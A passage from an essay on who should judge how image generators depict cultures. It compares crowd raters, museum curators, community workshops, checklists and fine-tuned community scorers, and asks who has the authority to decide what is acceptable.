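Shared training also reduces how much each additional expert adds. If n judges make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then averaging their scores reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

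If the errors of 28 judges have a correlation of 0.5, the panel is equivalent to about two independent judges. Even at 0.1, it is equivalent to fewer than eight. Nobody knows the actual correlation for the trained readers, and kappa can't supply it because it doesn't distinguish shared errors from shared insight. The same formula applies to crowds, so a thousand raters with a common misconception may be equivalent to only a handful of independent ones.

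Professionals don't always agree with one another, either. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked three professional copy-editors to say which texts were "slop", a loose term for poor, generic AI writing. Kappa between pairs of editors ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, which is close to chance. They agreed more on which passages had problems. Shaib and colleagues point out that kappa is lower because the slop label was rare, but other measures also showed little agreement on the overall verdict. The editors seem to have noticed many of the same faults but had no shared standard for how many make a text slop.

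Agreement is more persuasive when people reach it by different routes. If a curator in London and a weaver in Isfahan both say that a carpet's border belongs to another town, they are less likely to share a mistake than two curators who studied under the same professor. A check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a dated carpet or a legible inscription, is better still.

### The missing experiment

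No published study appears to have shown curators and a crowd the same generated pictures of a culture and checked their answers against documents or surviving objects. A researcher could do this fairly cheaply. Some pictures would contain faults established in advance from that evidence, such as nonsense script or a mismatched medallion and border. Others would be accurate but might look wrong to outsiders, such as a Qajar beauty with a moustache, so that a judge couldn't do well by objecting to everything.

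Four groups would judge the same pictures: curators who specialise in the culture, curators from other fields, lay people from the country and an ordinary crowd. If curators of, say, Dutch painting did no better than the crowd on Persian carpets, the specialists' advantage would come more from local knowledge than from curatorial training. Every group should get the same pay and time per picture, and the researcher should compare individual curators with both single lay raters and pooled lay votes.

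Some disagreements, such as whether a picture reduces Persian writing to decoration, couldn't be checked against a known answer. In these cases, the researcher could show each group the other's reasons and see who changes their mind. If lay Iranians often accepted a curator's objection after hearing it, the curator had probably noticed something they cared about but had missed. If they understood the objection and still disagreed, more expertise wouldn't settle the matter.

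## Can members of the depicted community judge without curators?

The people a picture depicts are the obvious alternative to an ordinary crowd or a curator. How others see them affects their lives, and they know details of daily life that few museums record. Nayak and colleagues drew on this knowledge by recruiting raters from each country, but those raters worked alone and answered questions the researchers had set.

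Other researchers have given community members a larger role. Mack (2024) held eight focus groups with 25 people with disabilities, and *They only care to show us the wheelchair* reports that image generators kept repeating a few reductive types. Cynthia Bennett and colleagues object in *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025) that researchers often lead such evaluations even when communities are supposed to be at the centre. Bennett's team had 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or access needs write and edit their own prompts.

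### Thin and thick evaluation

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle asked how to describe a person closing one eye. A thin description records only the movement, while a thick description also explains what the person meant by it, since the same movement can be a conspirator's signal, a flirtation, a parody of someone else's wink or practice for the parody. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up the distinction and argued that researchers studying a culture have to interpret what people do as well as record it.

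Rida Qadri, who had led the Persian Gulf study, and three other Google researchers applied this idea to image generators. In their terms, a thin evaluation checks visible facts in a picture, while a thick evaluation also interprets what those facts mean to the people depicted, usually through discussion.

Qadri and colleagues worked with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Local research partners recruited participants who differed in locally important ways, such as belonging to a religious minority, and did not select for training in art or museums. Each participant wrote prompts that combined an identity with a place or event, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. One of the researchers generated the images, and each participant first commented on their own set individually. They then met in groups for about four hours to compare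 their comments, try new prompts and discuss the results. The researchers deliberately did not define "good" or "representation" for them.

From these comments and discussions, Qadri and colleagues identified five dimensions on which people judged the images.

| Dimension | What people looked for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a particular object looks as it really does | Participants could not get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure |
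| Missingness | Whether expected things are absent | Sri Lanka is an island, but the pictures never showed a beach |
| Specificity | Whether details belong to the right group or region | One woman's sari looked northern Indian to a participant who knew how Marathi saris differ |
| Coherence | Whether the parts of a scene fit together and people behave plausibly | People were boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
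| Connotation | What the picture implies | Everyone in a set of Pakistani pictures had a beard, which recalled a Western stereotype |

Anyone with a good photograph of the Lotus Tower could check the first of these. The others take more knowledge, and some are easy to miss when a rater sees one image at a time, because the fault appears only across the set. Nothing is wrong with a single picture of a bearded man in Pakistan, or of Sri Lanka without a beach, so a rater could reasonably approve every picture in a faulty set.

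The participants made all five kinds of judgement without a curator. One Pakistani participant complained that pictures without any women made the country look as if it were living 200 years ago, and wondered what "they" thought of "us". The curator in the Persian Gulf study made a similar point about an outsider's version of Persia. The curator could also say where that version came from, which might help a developer trace the fault to old pictures in the training data, but people could notice the problem without knowing that history.

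Participants often struggled to explain what was wrong, and several could say only that "there's a vibe". Curators, who write about pictures for a living, might help people put such reactions into words, but the curators' words could replace theirs. Nobody in these workshops tested whether participants needed this help.

### What members of a community don't agree on or know

Workshop participants also disagreed with each other. In Pakistan, one participant asked whether people wanted AI to "wash away our sins" by leaving electricity poles out of city scenes. Another said ambassadors would want whitewashed pictures, but the group wanted the poles and the stray cats. One person thought pictures of Pakistani women should show the traditional dress that most women wear, and another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society".

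The argument about clothes is partly about how common each kind is, so a survey could help to settle it, but the argument about electricity poles is about what the pictures are for. A tourist board and a newspaper could both be right to want different pictures, and a curator couldn't decide between them just by knowing Lahore.

Other differences were gaps in knowledge. When the Pakistani group discussed Nauroz, a new year festival, a participant from Skardu described ten days of celebrations with contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. Another participant's community celebrated with music and sports. A third had never heard of anyone celebrating Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If the third participant had been alone when rating a picture of the festival, being Pakistani would not have helped much. In the group, the others supplied the missing knowledge within a few sentences, which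 averaging three separate scores would not have done.

Discussion works this way only if somebody in the room knows the answer. One Indian participant said that women in Punjab no longer covered their heads, even in villages, on the grounds of not having seen any who did. That is decent evidence about the participant's acquaintances but weaker evidence about a state with tens of millions of people. Members also know their own lifetimes best. A group of Iranians in their twenties might be as surprised by a faithful Qajar portrait as an ordinary crowd. For historical subjects, a curator or archivist with access to the photographs has a clear advantage.

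Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, combined group discussion with scores. The project involved 59 people from 19 countries. The researchers had planned to build a checklist of cultural elements and use it as a benchmark, but participants in their first workshops, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned them against a universal test. They adopted a procedure with six steps instead:

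1. Evaluators write a short statement about who they are and which culture they belong to.
2. They agree on the exact prompts.
3. They write down what they expect a picture to include and leave out.
4. They generate at least three pictures from each prompt.
5. They score each picture for realism, stereotypes and their own emotional response.
6. They discuss the results as a group.

The third step is a sensible addition to what Qadri and colleagues did, because people who have already written "beach" are more likely to notice that a beach is missing.

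Small groups from eight countries tried the procedure on 312 pictures from Google's Gemini. They found stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the pictures, and considered about half of those demeaning. Agreement within the groups was mostly low. Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the questions, ranged from −0.06 in the Nigerian group to 0.53 in the Pakistani one, though with only three or four people in a group these figures are rough. Some of the disagreement clearly arose because evaluators from the same country noticed different things. When Gemini dressed Swiss people in Bavarian lederhosen, the only German-speaking Swiss evaluator marked the pictures down, but the French-speaking evaluators didn't notice the mistake.

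The Swiss group called every picture stereotypical but none demeaning, explaining that Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to attract tourists. The Ugandan evaluators found 60% of their pictures demeaning, partly because even prompts for Kampala, the capital, produced rural scenes and poor people. One evaluator feared that such pictures would keep tourists away. An outsider could have spotted the stereotypes in both sets but would have had to guess which ones the evaluators found demeaning.

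The people in the first workshops wanted both communities and specialists involved, although the results above might seem to favour communities. Of the 34 participants, 29 described themselves as experts in a relevant field. The experts proposed that developers consult and hire historians, local artists, anthropologists and other cultural experts. Experts often recommend hiring people like themselves, so this is weak evidence that the hiring would help, and Kiden and colleagues did not test it. They concluded from the same workshops that members of a culture should carry out the evaluation, presumably with specialists as well.

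### Turning a discussion into a checklist

A group can't spend four hours discussing every image a developer wants to check, so Johnson and colleagues tried turning discussions into rubrics, or scoring checklists, that a program could apply. They asked ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK about a guide cane and a braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille). They also asked nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu about a board game called pallanguzhi and a drum called the mridangam, and eight people from neighbouring Kerala about the white and gold Kasavu saree and the snake boat.

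Participants looked at real photographs or generated images and said whether a company could show each one to the public, and why. The researchers read descriptions aloud to blind participants, most of whom brought a sighted friend or relative who could tell them more. The researchers then wrote five to ten yes-or-no criteria for each object, and an image had to meet all of them to pass. For example, a guide cane must have a white section, a straight handle and a tip at the bottom. It must not look like a wooden walking stick, which participants associated with sighted people.

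To see whether the workshops were needed, the team also asked GPT-4o to write checklists. Its checklist for the saree was similar to the community's. But its checklist for the braille notetaker required a screen for visual feedback, which is of no use to a blind person, and its checklist for the mridangam left out the black circular membrane on the drumheads, which is essential to the sound. So for at least some objects, people who use them supplied knowledge the model lacked.

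The final checklist leaves out some of what participants said. Blind participants preferred pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards, but the checklist also accepts ordinary keyboards, which many real notetakers have. The team also dropped criteria on which people disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. This affects many cases, because participants disagreed about the acceptability of 33% of the workshop images and 63% of the images of the board game. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the agreed criteria may favour the dominant view within a community.

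The team tested the checklists on 300 new images, ten of each object from each of five generators. The researcher who had led the work on each checklist applied it by hand, and GPT-4o applied it too. The last column of the table adds a comparison with a program that rejects every image.

| Object | Researcher's pass rate | GPT-4o's pass rate | Agreement between them | Agreement if the program rejects everything |
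|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Snake boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 78% to 88% of the time, but most of the images were bad, so a program that rejected them all would have matched or beaten it on every object except the cane. GPT-4o also tended to be too lenient, passing more images than the researcher did for five of the six objects. It passed about ten of the 50 images of notetakers, and the researcher had rejected roughly seven of those ten. It was reliable on colour, agreeing with the researcher 98% of the time about whether a cane had a white section, but it agreed only 39% of the time about whether the dots formed valid braille. Newer models may well do better,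 and the checklists could still be used with them.

The comparison also doesn't show how well GPT-4o agrees with the community, because the human answers came from one researcher per object. A second researcher, who had not dealt with the participants, applied the same checklists and agreed with the first on only 64% of the guide cane images, but on at least 88% of the images of every other object. One criterion ruled out "heavy embellishments" on the saree, which the second researcher took to mean any embellishment. The first, who had run the workshop, remembered that participants accepted a decorated border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree, a distinction missing from the written checklist.

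### Training a program on one person's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* describes a method that needs no written criteria. The researchers trained a program, called a Community Scorer, for each of three disability organisations. One organisation represents people with visual impairments in Kenya, and the other two represent people with dwarfism in Kenya and the United States.

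The method starts with a Community Library, which Thieme, Marques and colleagues developed with the same organisations (*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, 2026). Each organisation collected 400 real photographs that show its community as members would like to be seen. It grouped the photographs under themes such as education or employment and described what mattered in each one.

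The scorer team then picked 100 descriptions from a library and gave each to three image generators, which produced about 300 images per community. The researchers removed the most offensive results, such as a person with dwarfism drawn with pointy ears. A community lead, whom the organisation had designated to rate images on its behalf, scored the rest from 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings to fine-tune Phi-4-multimodal, a fairly small model that takes images and text, to predict the lead's score for images it hadn't seen.

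For the test, the researchers wrote 40 simpler prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking". The same leads rated between 90 and 120 of the resulting images. The table gives Kendall's tau between each program's ranking of the images and the lead's.

| Program | Visual impairment, Kenya | Dwarfism, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between image and prompt) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
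| HPSv2 (general preference) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore (match, judged by a larger model) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 before fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.50 means that the program puts 75 out of 100 pairs of images in the same order as the lead does. A tau of 0.22 means it matches the lead on about 61, compared with 50 for guessing. HPSv2, which predicts average taste well, was close to guessing for the Kenyan dwarfism organisation.

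The Community Scorers clearly improved on the same model before fine-tuning. Their advantage over LLaVAScore, the best of the ready-made programs overall, is less certain. The differences in tau were 0.07, 0.15 and 0.16, with p-values of 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. Because the researchers made three comparisons, they required a p-value below about 0.017, which none of the differences met. With only about a hundred images per community, the test could easily have missed a real advantage. The ready-made programs also had no information about what the leads wanted, so a developer might do as well by describing a lead's priorities to a stronger model, which would be cheaper than collecting 300 ratings.

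The researchers also tried the scorers as filters that kept only images with a predicted score of at least 4. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 kept 95% to 100% of the images, good or bad. The Community Scorers kept 20% to 50% of the images that the leads had rated 1 or 2, and 69% to 90% of those they had rated 4 or 5. If a batch contained equal numbers of good and bad images, 58% of the images kept would be good at the worst ends of those ranges, and 82% at the best ends. The filter would be a useful first pass, but it lets through too many bad images for a developer to rely on it alone.

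Even a lead does not rate images with perfect consistency, so we should not expect the scorer to match the leads perfectly. The lead for the Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments rated some images again six months later, and the weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54. The other leads did not repeat their ratings, so their consistency is unknown. The scorer's weighted kappa with the lead who rated twice was 0.24, so it agreed with that lead much less than the lead agreed with their own earlier ratings.

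Most of the lead's changes were by a single point. On a second look, the lead noticed blindfolds and implausible guide dogs they had missed before, and the researchers think the lead had become more observant. If they are right, some of the ratings used to train the scorer were mistakes by the lead's later standard. A developer could reduce the problem by having the lead rate a practice set first.

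### The community lead as an intermediary

These projects did without museum curators, but someone still had to do much of a curator's work. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) examines how the same three organisations wanted to license their photographs. It reports that the leads found photographs, made all the final decisions about what went into the collection, dealt with the researchers and helped members form a view about AI images.

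Becker would have called this selection "editing". The leads are also gatekeepers, since they can keep a photograph out of the library, and a filter trained on their ratings could block images they never see. So the community lead is an intermediary between pictures and the public, like a curator, but is chosen by a community organisation instead of a museum.

The preparation is different too. The Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments represents more than 3,000 learners in 250 schools and colleges. Its work began with a workshop for 16 people with visual impairments, followed by trips to urban and rural schools, and more than 50 members helped produce and review photographs. After about three months, the lead could easily state the community's priorities. Such consultation is a good way to learn what members think, and a curator could learn the same things by doing the same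 work. Whether it entitles a lead to speak for everyone else is a separate question from whether the lead judges well.

Choksi and colleagues report that two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented. This implies that the third did not, so membership was apparently not essential to the role. The results don't show whether membership mattered, because each lead judged different images and nobody else rated them.

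The priorities would have been hard to guess. The Kenyan lead wanted pictures in which blind learners have their hands correctly placed on a device and study alongside sighted classmates. A picture that showed this in a convincing Kenyan classroom would get a high rating even if the braille device was imperfect. But a notetaker with invalid braille fails the checklist from Johnson and colleagues' workshops with blind people in Britain. The standards differ partly because the British participants were told to judge the object and ignore the scene. Still, a developer who consulted only one of these groups about "blind people" could easily apply its standard to the other.

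The Kenyan priorities were also meant to counter a belief, held by some people in Kenya, that educating blind children is pointless because there are few jobs for them, so the organisation wanted pictures of blind people studying and working. The scorer therefore predicts how a community wants others to see it, which can differ from how its members live. A picture of a blind graduate who can't find work could be accurate but still get a low score. A charity choosing images for a campaign could reasonably leave that picture out, but an archivist documenting blind people's lives in Kenya would have good reason to keep it.

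## Who gives curators and archivists the right to decide what is acceptable?

A charity and an archivist could disagree about a picture of an unemployed blind graduate without either being wrong. To choose between them, a developer has to know who has the right to decide as well as who knows most. Even a curator with decades of knowledge may lack the right to decide for other people.

### Evidence and authority

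Coyne separates three roles that raters can play when a company uses their judgements to train a language model. People who judge pictures can play the same roles. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence model, raters help the designers learn a fact or a community's opinion. In the authority model, raters have some right to decide, so the designers have a reason to comply even when they think the raters are wrong.

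OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a 2022 language model, to their own preferences. They tended to turn away applicants for rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic mostly let its crowd workers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmless, which Coyne reads as a request for evidence. Coyne's examples of the authority model include jury learning, a method that predicts each rater's answers separately. The developer still chooses which groups determine the result, and in what proportions.

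The role affects whom a company should hire, how it should check them and how it should combine their answers.

| What raters do | Whom to select | How to check them | How to pool their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' views | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare their answers with the designers' own | A single yes or no is usually enough |
| Give evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | See whether they agree with one another | A single yes or no is usually enough |
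| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know what the community thinks | Don't rely on agreement, since people's views may differ | Keep the percentages |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Don't rely on agreement | Work out what is fair, perhaps starting from majority rule |

Suppose 60 of 100 Iranians approve of a gift-shop picture of Persia and 40 object. If the developer wants to know what Iranians think, it needs the 60-40 split, and recording only "approved" loses much of that information. If the 100 people have authority to decide, the majority might reasonably win, but then it matters whether the same 40 people lose every vote.

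A curator who says that a motif first appeared in the seventeenth century is making a factual claim. The developer can ask for dated examples, and good examples give anyone a reason to believe the curator. A curator who rules that pictures of Iran should show fewer carpets and more office workers is deciding how the country should look to others. Even great expertise in carpets doesn't give the curator a better claim to decide that than a bus driver in Shiraz has.

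Coyne would settle some of these questions with evidence instead of authority. Whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on what a community believes, so Coyne recommends collecting evidence of those beliefs. If nearly all Iranians found a picture insulting, a developer could learn this from a survey without a ruling from a curator. A curator might be unusually good at predicting the survey's result, but the survey could show that the curator was wrong.

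Authority matters more when reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question, as when the Pakistani workshop participants argued over electricity poles. A poll could show how many people want the poles in the picture, but not whether the majority should decide.

The wording of a question can also change a rater's role. Raters give evidence when they answer "Would most people in your community find this offensive?", but they make a decision when they answer "Should the system be unable to produce this?" Johnson and colleagues asked whether a company could show an image to the public, which is close to asking for a decision. Dropping the disputed criteria was a sensible way to write a checklist, but it is hard to justify if the participants were supposed to have authority, because the researchers decided what to do with the dissent.

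### Samples and delegates

Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has authority just by being a rater. A group can acquire some authority, like what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the designers agree to follow its decisions. Neither a curator nor a single community lead is a representative sample. A national panel from a recruitment website doesn't qualify either if it consists of whoever signed up.

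Coyne mentions consent and democratic representation as other sources of authority, and points out that people who hold authority can delegate some of it, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. Coyne uses this to explain how an AI company could hand decisions to raters, but a community could presumably do the same. Delegation would explain how a community lead who doesn't share a disability could still act for a disability organisation, much as a lawyer acts for a client. A community could also appoint a curator, whose right to decide would come from the appointment and end if the community withdrew it.

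An organisation can delegate decisions to a lead on behalf of its members, but people who never joined have not agreed to anything. The lead's authority is also limited to what they were appointed to do. If an organisation of blind people in Kenya chooses someone to rate pictures of its learners, that person has no obvious right to decide how a generator should show blind people in Brazil. A program that applies the lead's ratings to new pictures also produces ratings that nobody in the organisation has seen, so the organisation would need some way to inspect and overrule it.

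The company must also be willing to comply with the verdicts of curators and community leads. If it overrules every verdict it dislikes, it is treating them as advisers. Coyne warns that a company can advertise its raters' independence while keeping most of the control, which makes the raters seem responsible for harm that is still mostly the company's responsibility. A press release announcing that museum curators had approved an image generator could easily have this effect.

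### The record of museums and archives

Museums and archives have authority over their own displays and catalogues. Critics doubt that these institutions should have a say in how everyone else depicts a culture, partly because of how the institutions built their collections.

Jaillant and colleagues review research on colonial archives, which tend to preserve the voice of the rulers and neglect the people they ruled. *D2.2 Community Interactions* (Beirigo and Groot, 2024) describes one such archive in Belgium, which holds photographs from the missions that Flemish Franciscans ran in southern Congo from 1920. The Franciscans wrote most of the surviving captions, and the archive's staff had described the collection only in general terms. An archivist who relied on those captions would learn more about how the missionaries saw the Congolese than about how the Congolese saw themselves.

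Other gaps come from ordinary collecting policies. The Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision, the country's largest audiovisual archive, collects mainly public radio and television. When Dutch people of Surinamese descent searched its catalogue, many found little of use. The institute's staff had expected offensive words to be the main problem, but after the first session they concluded that omissions and one-sided descriptions mattered more. They admitted that the cataloguers had lacked the cultural knowledge to describe the material well.

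Researchers have also measured whose work museums collect. In *Diversity of artists in major U.S. museums*, Topaz, Klingenberg and colleagues (2019) sampled about 10,000 artist records from the online catalogues of 18 American museums in 2017 and 2018. At least five crowd workers looked up each artist, and from their answers the researchers estimated that 85% of the artists were white and 87% were men. When the researchers checked a few hundred of the records themselves, they found one mistake about ethnicity and none about gender, so the crowd seems to have done this job well.

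The study counted only named individuals and left out records such as "North American Indian", so the 85% figure does not cover makers whose names the museums never recorded. The museums' focus on particular periods and regions was only weakly related to the diversity of their artists, which suggests that museums could diversify without changing the kinds of art they collect.

Recent buying has not closed the gap. A survey of 26 major American museums by the journalists Charlotte Burns and Julia Halperin found that women made 11% of the works acquired between 2008 and 2018 and accounted for 14% of exhibitions (Smithsonian Magazine). In a later survey covering 2008 to 2020, works by Black American artists made up 2.2% of acquisitions, according to Artnet News. For Black American women the figure was 0.5%, about a thirteenth of their share of the population (The Art Newspaper, 2022).

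Even matching the population might not be enough. Artnet News' *1,760 Won’t Do* objects that Native Americans are a small share of the US population partly because of the violence of US policy. A museum that used today's population as its target would carry the effects of that violence into its collection.

Museum staff have changed faster than the collections. Ithaka S+R's *Art Museum Staff Demographic Survey 2022* covered 328 North American museums and found that people of colour held no more than a fifth of leadership and conservation posts. But the number of Black curatorial staff had quadrupled since 2015, and women held more than three quarters of the posts classed as intellectual leadership. Museums Moving Forward, which studies working conditions in American art museums, surveyed 3,102 staff between November 2024 and February 2025. Of those who answered, 67% were white.

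These figures weaken a museum's claim to authority, because an institution that has bought very little from a group is badly placed to speak for it. They don't show that curators get facts wrong, such as the date of a carpet. The figures also describe American museums, and a staff that perfectly matched the American population still wouldn't represent Iranians. Better hiring could broaden what a museum knows and make it fairer to job applicants, but it wouldn't give the museum a right to rule on other people's pictures.

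### Who gets called an expert

A company that wants expert judges may also overlook people whose knowledge comes from experience. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers in which experts or non-experts helped build machine-learning systems. Of these, 51 did not explicitly define either group. Where Díaz and Smith could identify a basis for expertise, it was usually education, a professional qualification or a job. Researchers rarely sought knowledge gained in other ways.

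In one study that Díaz and Smith cite, researchers asked graduate students in social work and members of the local community to label Twitter posts that might predict violence. The community members recognised details about gangs that the students missed, even though the students had professional training and coaching from community members. Díaz and Smith add that nobody knows how much this difference affected the resulting model.

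Because the review covers machine learning in general, including medicine and fraud detection, and selected papers by words in their titles, it can't show how often researchers ignore lived experience when they evaluate pictures of cultures. A degree is also a reasonable requirement for some of these jobs, such as reading the output of a hospital ventilator. But calling someone an "expert" gives them influence. A developer who calls a curator an expert on Iran and an Iranian weaver a "participant" has already decided whom to believe, perhaps without noticing.

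Díaz and Smith recommend that researchers state what kind of expertise they want and why. For a carpet, a developer might want a curator to date the design, a weaver to judge the knots and an Iranian household to say whether people would use it at home. In the papers Díaz and Smith reviewed, experts helped decide what a system should do in only four cases.

### Changing the catalogue

Some museums and archives have responded to criticism by revising their descriptions together with the people described. The European Union co-funded one such project, DE-BIAS, in 2023 and 2024. *Don’t Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's vocabulary of 687 contentious terms in English, French, German, Dutch and Italian. The editors used more than 170 published sources and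 held 12 sessions with over 60 community members and allies.

Each entry explains why people object to a term and suggests how to handle it. The database also keeps the sources and a history of changes. A program searches catalogue records for the terms. It uses a language model to check the context of ambiguous ones, so that it doesn't flag "race" in a description of a running event. Europeana, a website that brings together records from more than 3,200 European institutions, has run the program on over 7.9 million records. This produced more than 77,000 notes, which appear beside the original wording.

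Participants in several countries wanted explanations instead of deletions. In an online session for LGBTQIA+ people in Italy, participants argued that softening the language of old records would hide past discrimination and the resilience of those who fought it. The English vocabulary includes "queer" because English speakers used it as an insult before the community reclaimed it. The word entered Italian recently and with a positive meaning, so the Italian vocabulary leaves it out, and an editor who simply translated the English list would have wrongly included it.

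At a workshop held by the German film museum DFF, participants, mostly Jewish heritage and media professionals, reviewed online biographies of Jewish filmmakers. They objected to a statement that someone had "died" in a concentration camp when "murdered" was the accurate word, and they listed about 20 people whose biographies needed work. They were less sure that the museum had any right to emphasise a filmmaker's Jewish identity, since many of these people may not have considered it important until the Nazis forced it on them. As a compromise, the group agreed to revise the biographies of historical figures and leave those of living filmmakers alone.

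In these cases, curators and archivists corrected their own institutions' mistakes, but the institutions kept most of the control. They chose the topics, approached the representatives and edited the results. The Dutch archive invited a broadcaster, Sharma Soerjoesing-Chin A Foeng, to lead its sessions and to introduce the archive to others of Surinamese descent. Beirigo and Groot acknowledge that another group might have reached different conclusions. The participants supplied a great deal of evidence, including names of places, foods and rituals missing from the catalogue, but their community had not delegated authority to them.

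The sessions also covered only part of the vocabulary. Jewish participants discussed German terms, for example, while Dutch and French speakers discussed migration and the colonial past. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues explain that they lacked the time and money to have every community review every language. A program that searches for words also can't find missing information, which participants considered a persistent problem.

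Many participants were both community members and museum professionals. At London's Victoria and Albert Museum, seven curators and collection managers from the museum's LGBTQ working group took part. They could contribute both professional knowledge and personal experience, so developers don't always have to choose between the two. But belonging to a community doesn't make a curator, or anyone else, its representative.

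### Control over who may look

Some Indigenous peoples claim a right to control information and cultural material about them, whatever an archivist thinks of its value. The claim does not require them to prove that they know more than the archivist. Jaillant and colleagues mention the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE Principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) and the work of a Māori data sovereignty network.

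Communities that use Mukurtu, archive software that grew out of a project with the Warumungu community in Australia, can set rules so that only women or members of certain families, for example, can open a recording. An archivist who applies these rules is doing skilled work with authority delegated by the community. The archivist has to understand the rules but doesn't have to agree with them. The art historian in the Persian Gulf study who thought Iran might be better off keeping some secrets had no comparable body to consult.

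These rules are harder to apply to image generators. An archive can restrict access to a photograph of a ceremony, but if a company has already trained a model on it, the restriction doesn't remove what the model learned. The time to ask the community is therefore before training. Jaillant and colleagues quote the Vancouver Statement, a 2023 set of principles for digital collections, which advises institutions to keep in mind claims to data sovereignty because others may use their collections to train AI. Archivists have power at this stage because they can refuse to release a collection or insist that a company ask the community first.

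### Reasons and accountability

Curators and archivists can also be easier to hold to account than crowd raters. When a catalogue entry names its sources, critics have something to dispute, and the institution can correct the entry. A crowd rater usually leaves only a vote, so nobody can find out whether the rater misread the picture, disliked the colours or knew something important.

This is a good reason to involve curators, but it doesn't give them a right to decide. When a decision comes with reasons, other people can more easily catch a bad one and argue for a better one. A curator may answer to a museum's director and trustees rather than to the people in the pictures and, as Becker pointed out, may have an interest in the verdict. A company could also make crowd rating more accountable by collecting and publishing raters' reasons, as some researchers already do.

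### When a community disagrees

The DE-BIAS workshops produced several disputes that the participants could not resolve. At DFF's first workshop, in December 2023, some participants considered Yiddish words such as "Mischpoke" (family) discriminatory when used in German, while others thought they enriched the language. The editors included the words with a description of the disagreement and brought them to a different group the following summer. That group concluded that the words were not inherently antisemitic but could be in some contexts.

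Participants in the first workshop also disagreed about "Mädel", an ordinary German word for a girl that the Nazis used in the name of their girls' organisation. By September 2024, the editors had not decided whether to include it, partly because it might trigger many false alarms. This practical concern does not show which participants were right.

The Belgians of Congolese descent who discussed the missionaries' photographs preferred to put the pictures online with open questions and invite more people to comment, rather than try to reach a consensus. An archive can do this because a description can include several views. Adding a note also requires less authority than deleting a word, since a reader who rejects the note can still read the original.

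Even when a crowd votes, someone still has to decide the close cases. When DE-BIAS asked 145 people to vote on whether its program had flagged terms correctly, the organisers considered the voters' comments and decided any case in which the votes for and against differed by less than two. This is reasonable for testing software, but it would be harder to defend if the organisers were deciding whether a generator should refuse to depict a sacred object.

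A body that the community has appointed would have a better claim than a museum to decide what is acceptable, and a representative sample of the community might do where no such body exists. A curator could tell them what the object is and how people have used it, then leave the vote to them. If the people who consider the object sacred are a minority within the community, a simple majority may be unfair, so the community should agree on a voting rule before anyone sees the pictures.

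A generator can't attach a discussion to every picture, but its developer can publish how reviewers split and each side's reasons. The developer can also vary the output when a prompt allows it, so that some pictures of Lahore have electricity poles and others don't. Recording dissent lets later reviewers see whether an objection has grown or faded. The record should omit names unless people consent, because in a group of four, everyone will know who objected.

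## Does the argument hold for outputs that are not art?

Most of what generators produce never reaches a curator. People ask for stock pictures, advertisements, lesson materials, travel advice and answers about etiquette. The results end up on a website, in a classroom or with a single reader. The argument for curators, based on Becker, relied on pictures entering an art world, so it doesn't cover these outputs as it stands. But they can still misrepresent a culture, and someone has to notice when they do.

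To find a suitable judge, a developer could ask three questions about each kind of output:

1. Does it enter an art world? If it doesn't, nobody needs to predict how galleries would receive it.
2. Is there a fact to check it against? A photograph, a statistic or a document can often replace an expert's opinion.
3. Who bears the harm if it is wrong? Those people deserve a hearing even when someone else can check the facts better, and serious harm justifies a more expensive check.

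The answers differ a good deal across four cases.

| Output | Art world? | Fact to check? | Who bears the harm? | Who can judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous tower | Rarely | Its shape | Mainly whoever uses the picture | Anyone with a suitable photograph |
| A typical museum curator | Rarely | Workforce figures | People the pictures leave out | Anyone who can count, given the figures |
| Advice on a local custom | No | What local people expect | Visitors and their hosts | People who live by the custom |
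| A fake historical photograph | Rarely | Records, where they survive | Survivors, relatives and users of real photographs | Relatives, and archivists with the records |

### Landmarks

Any rater with a good photograph can check the shape of a landmark such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower. Errors also usually do little harm, since a travel company that publishes a picture of the wrong tower mostly suffers embarrassment.

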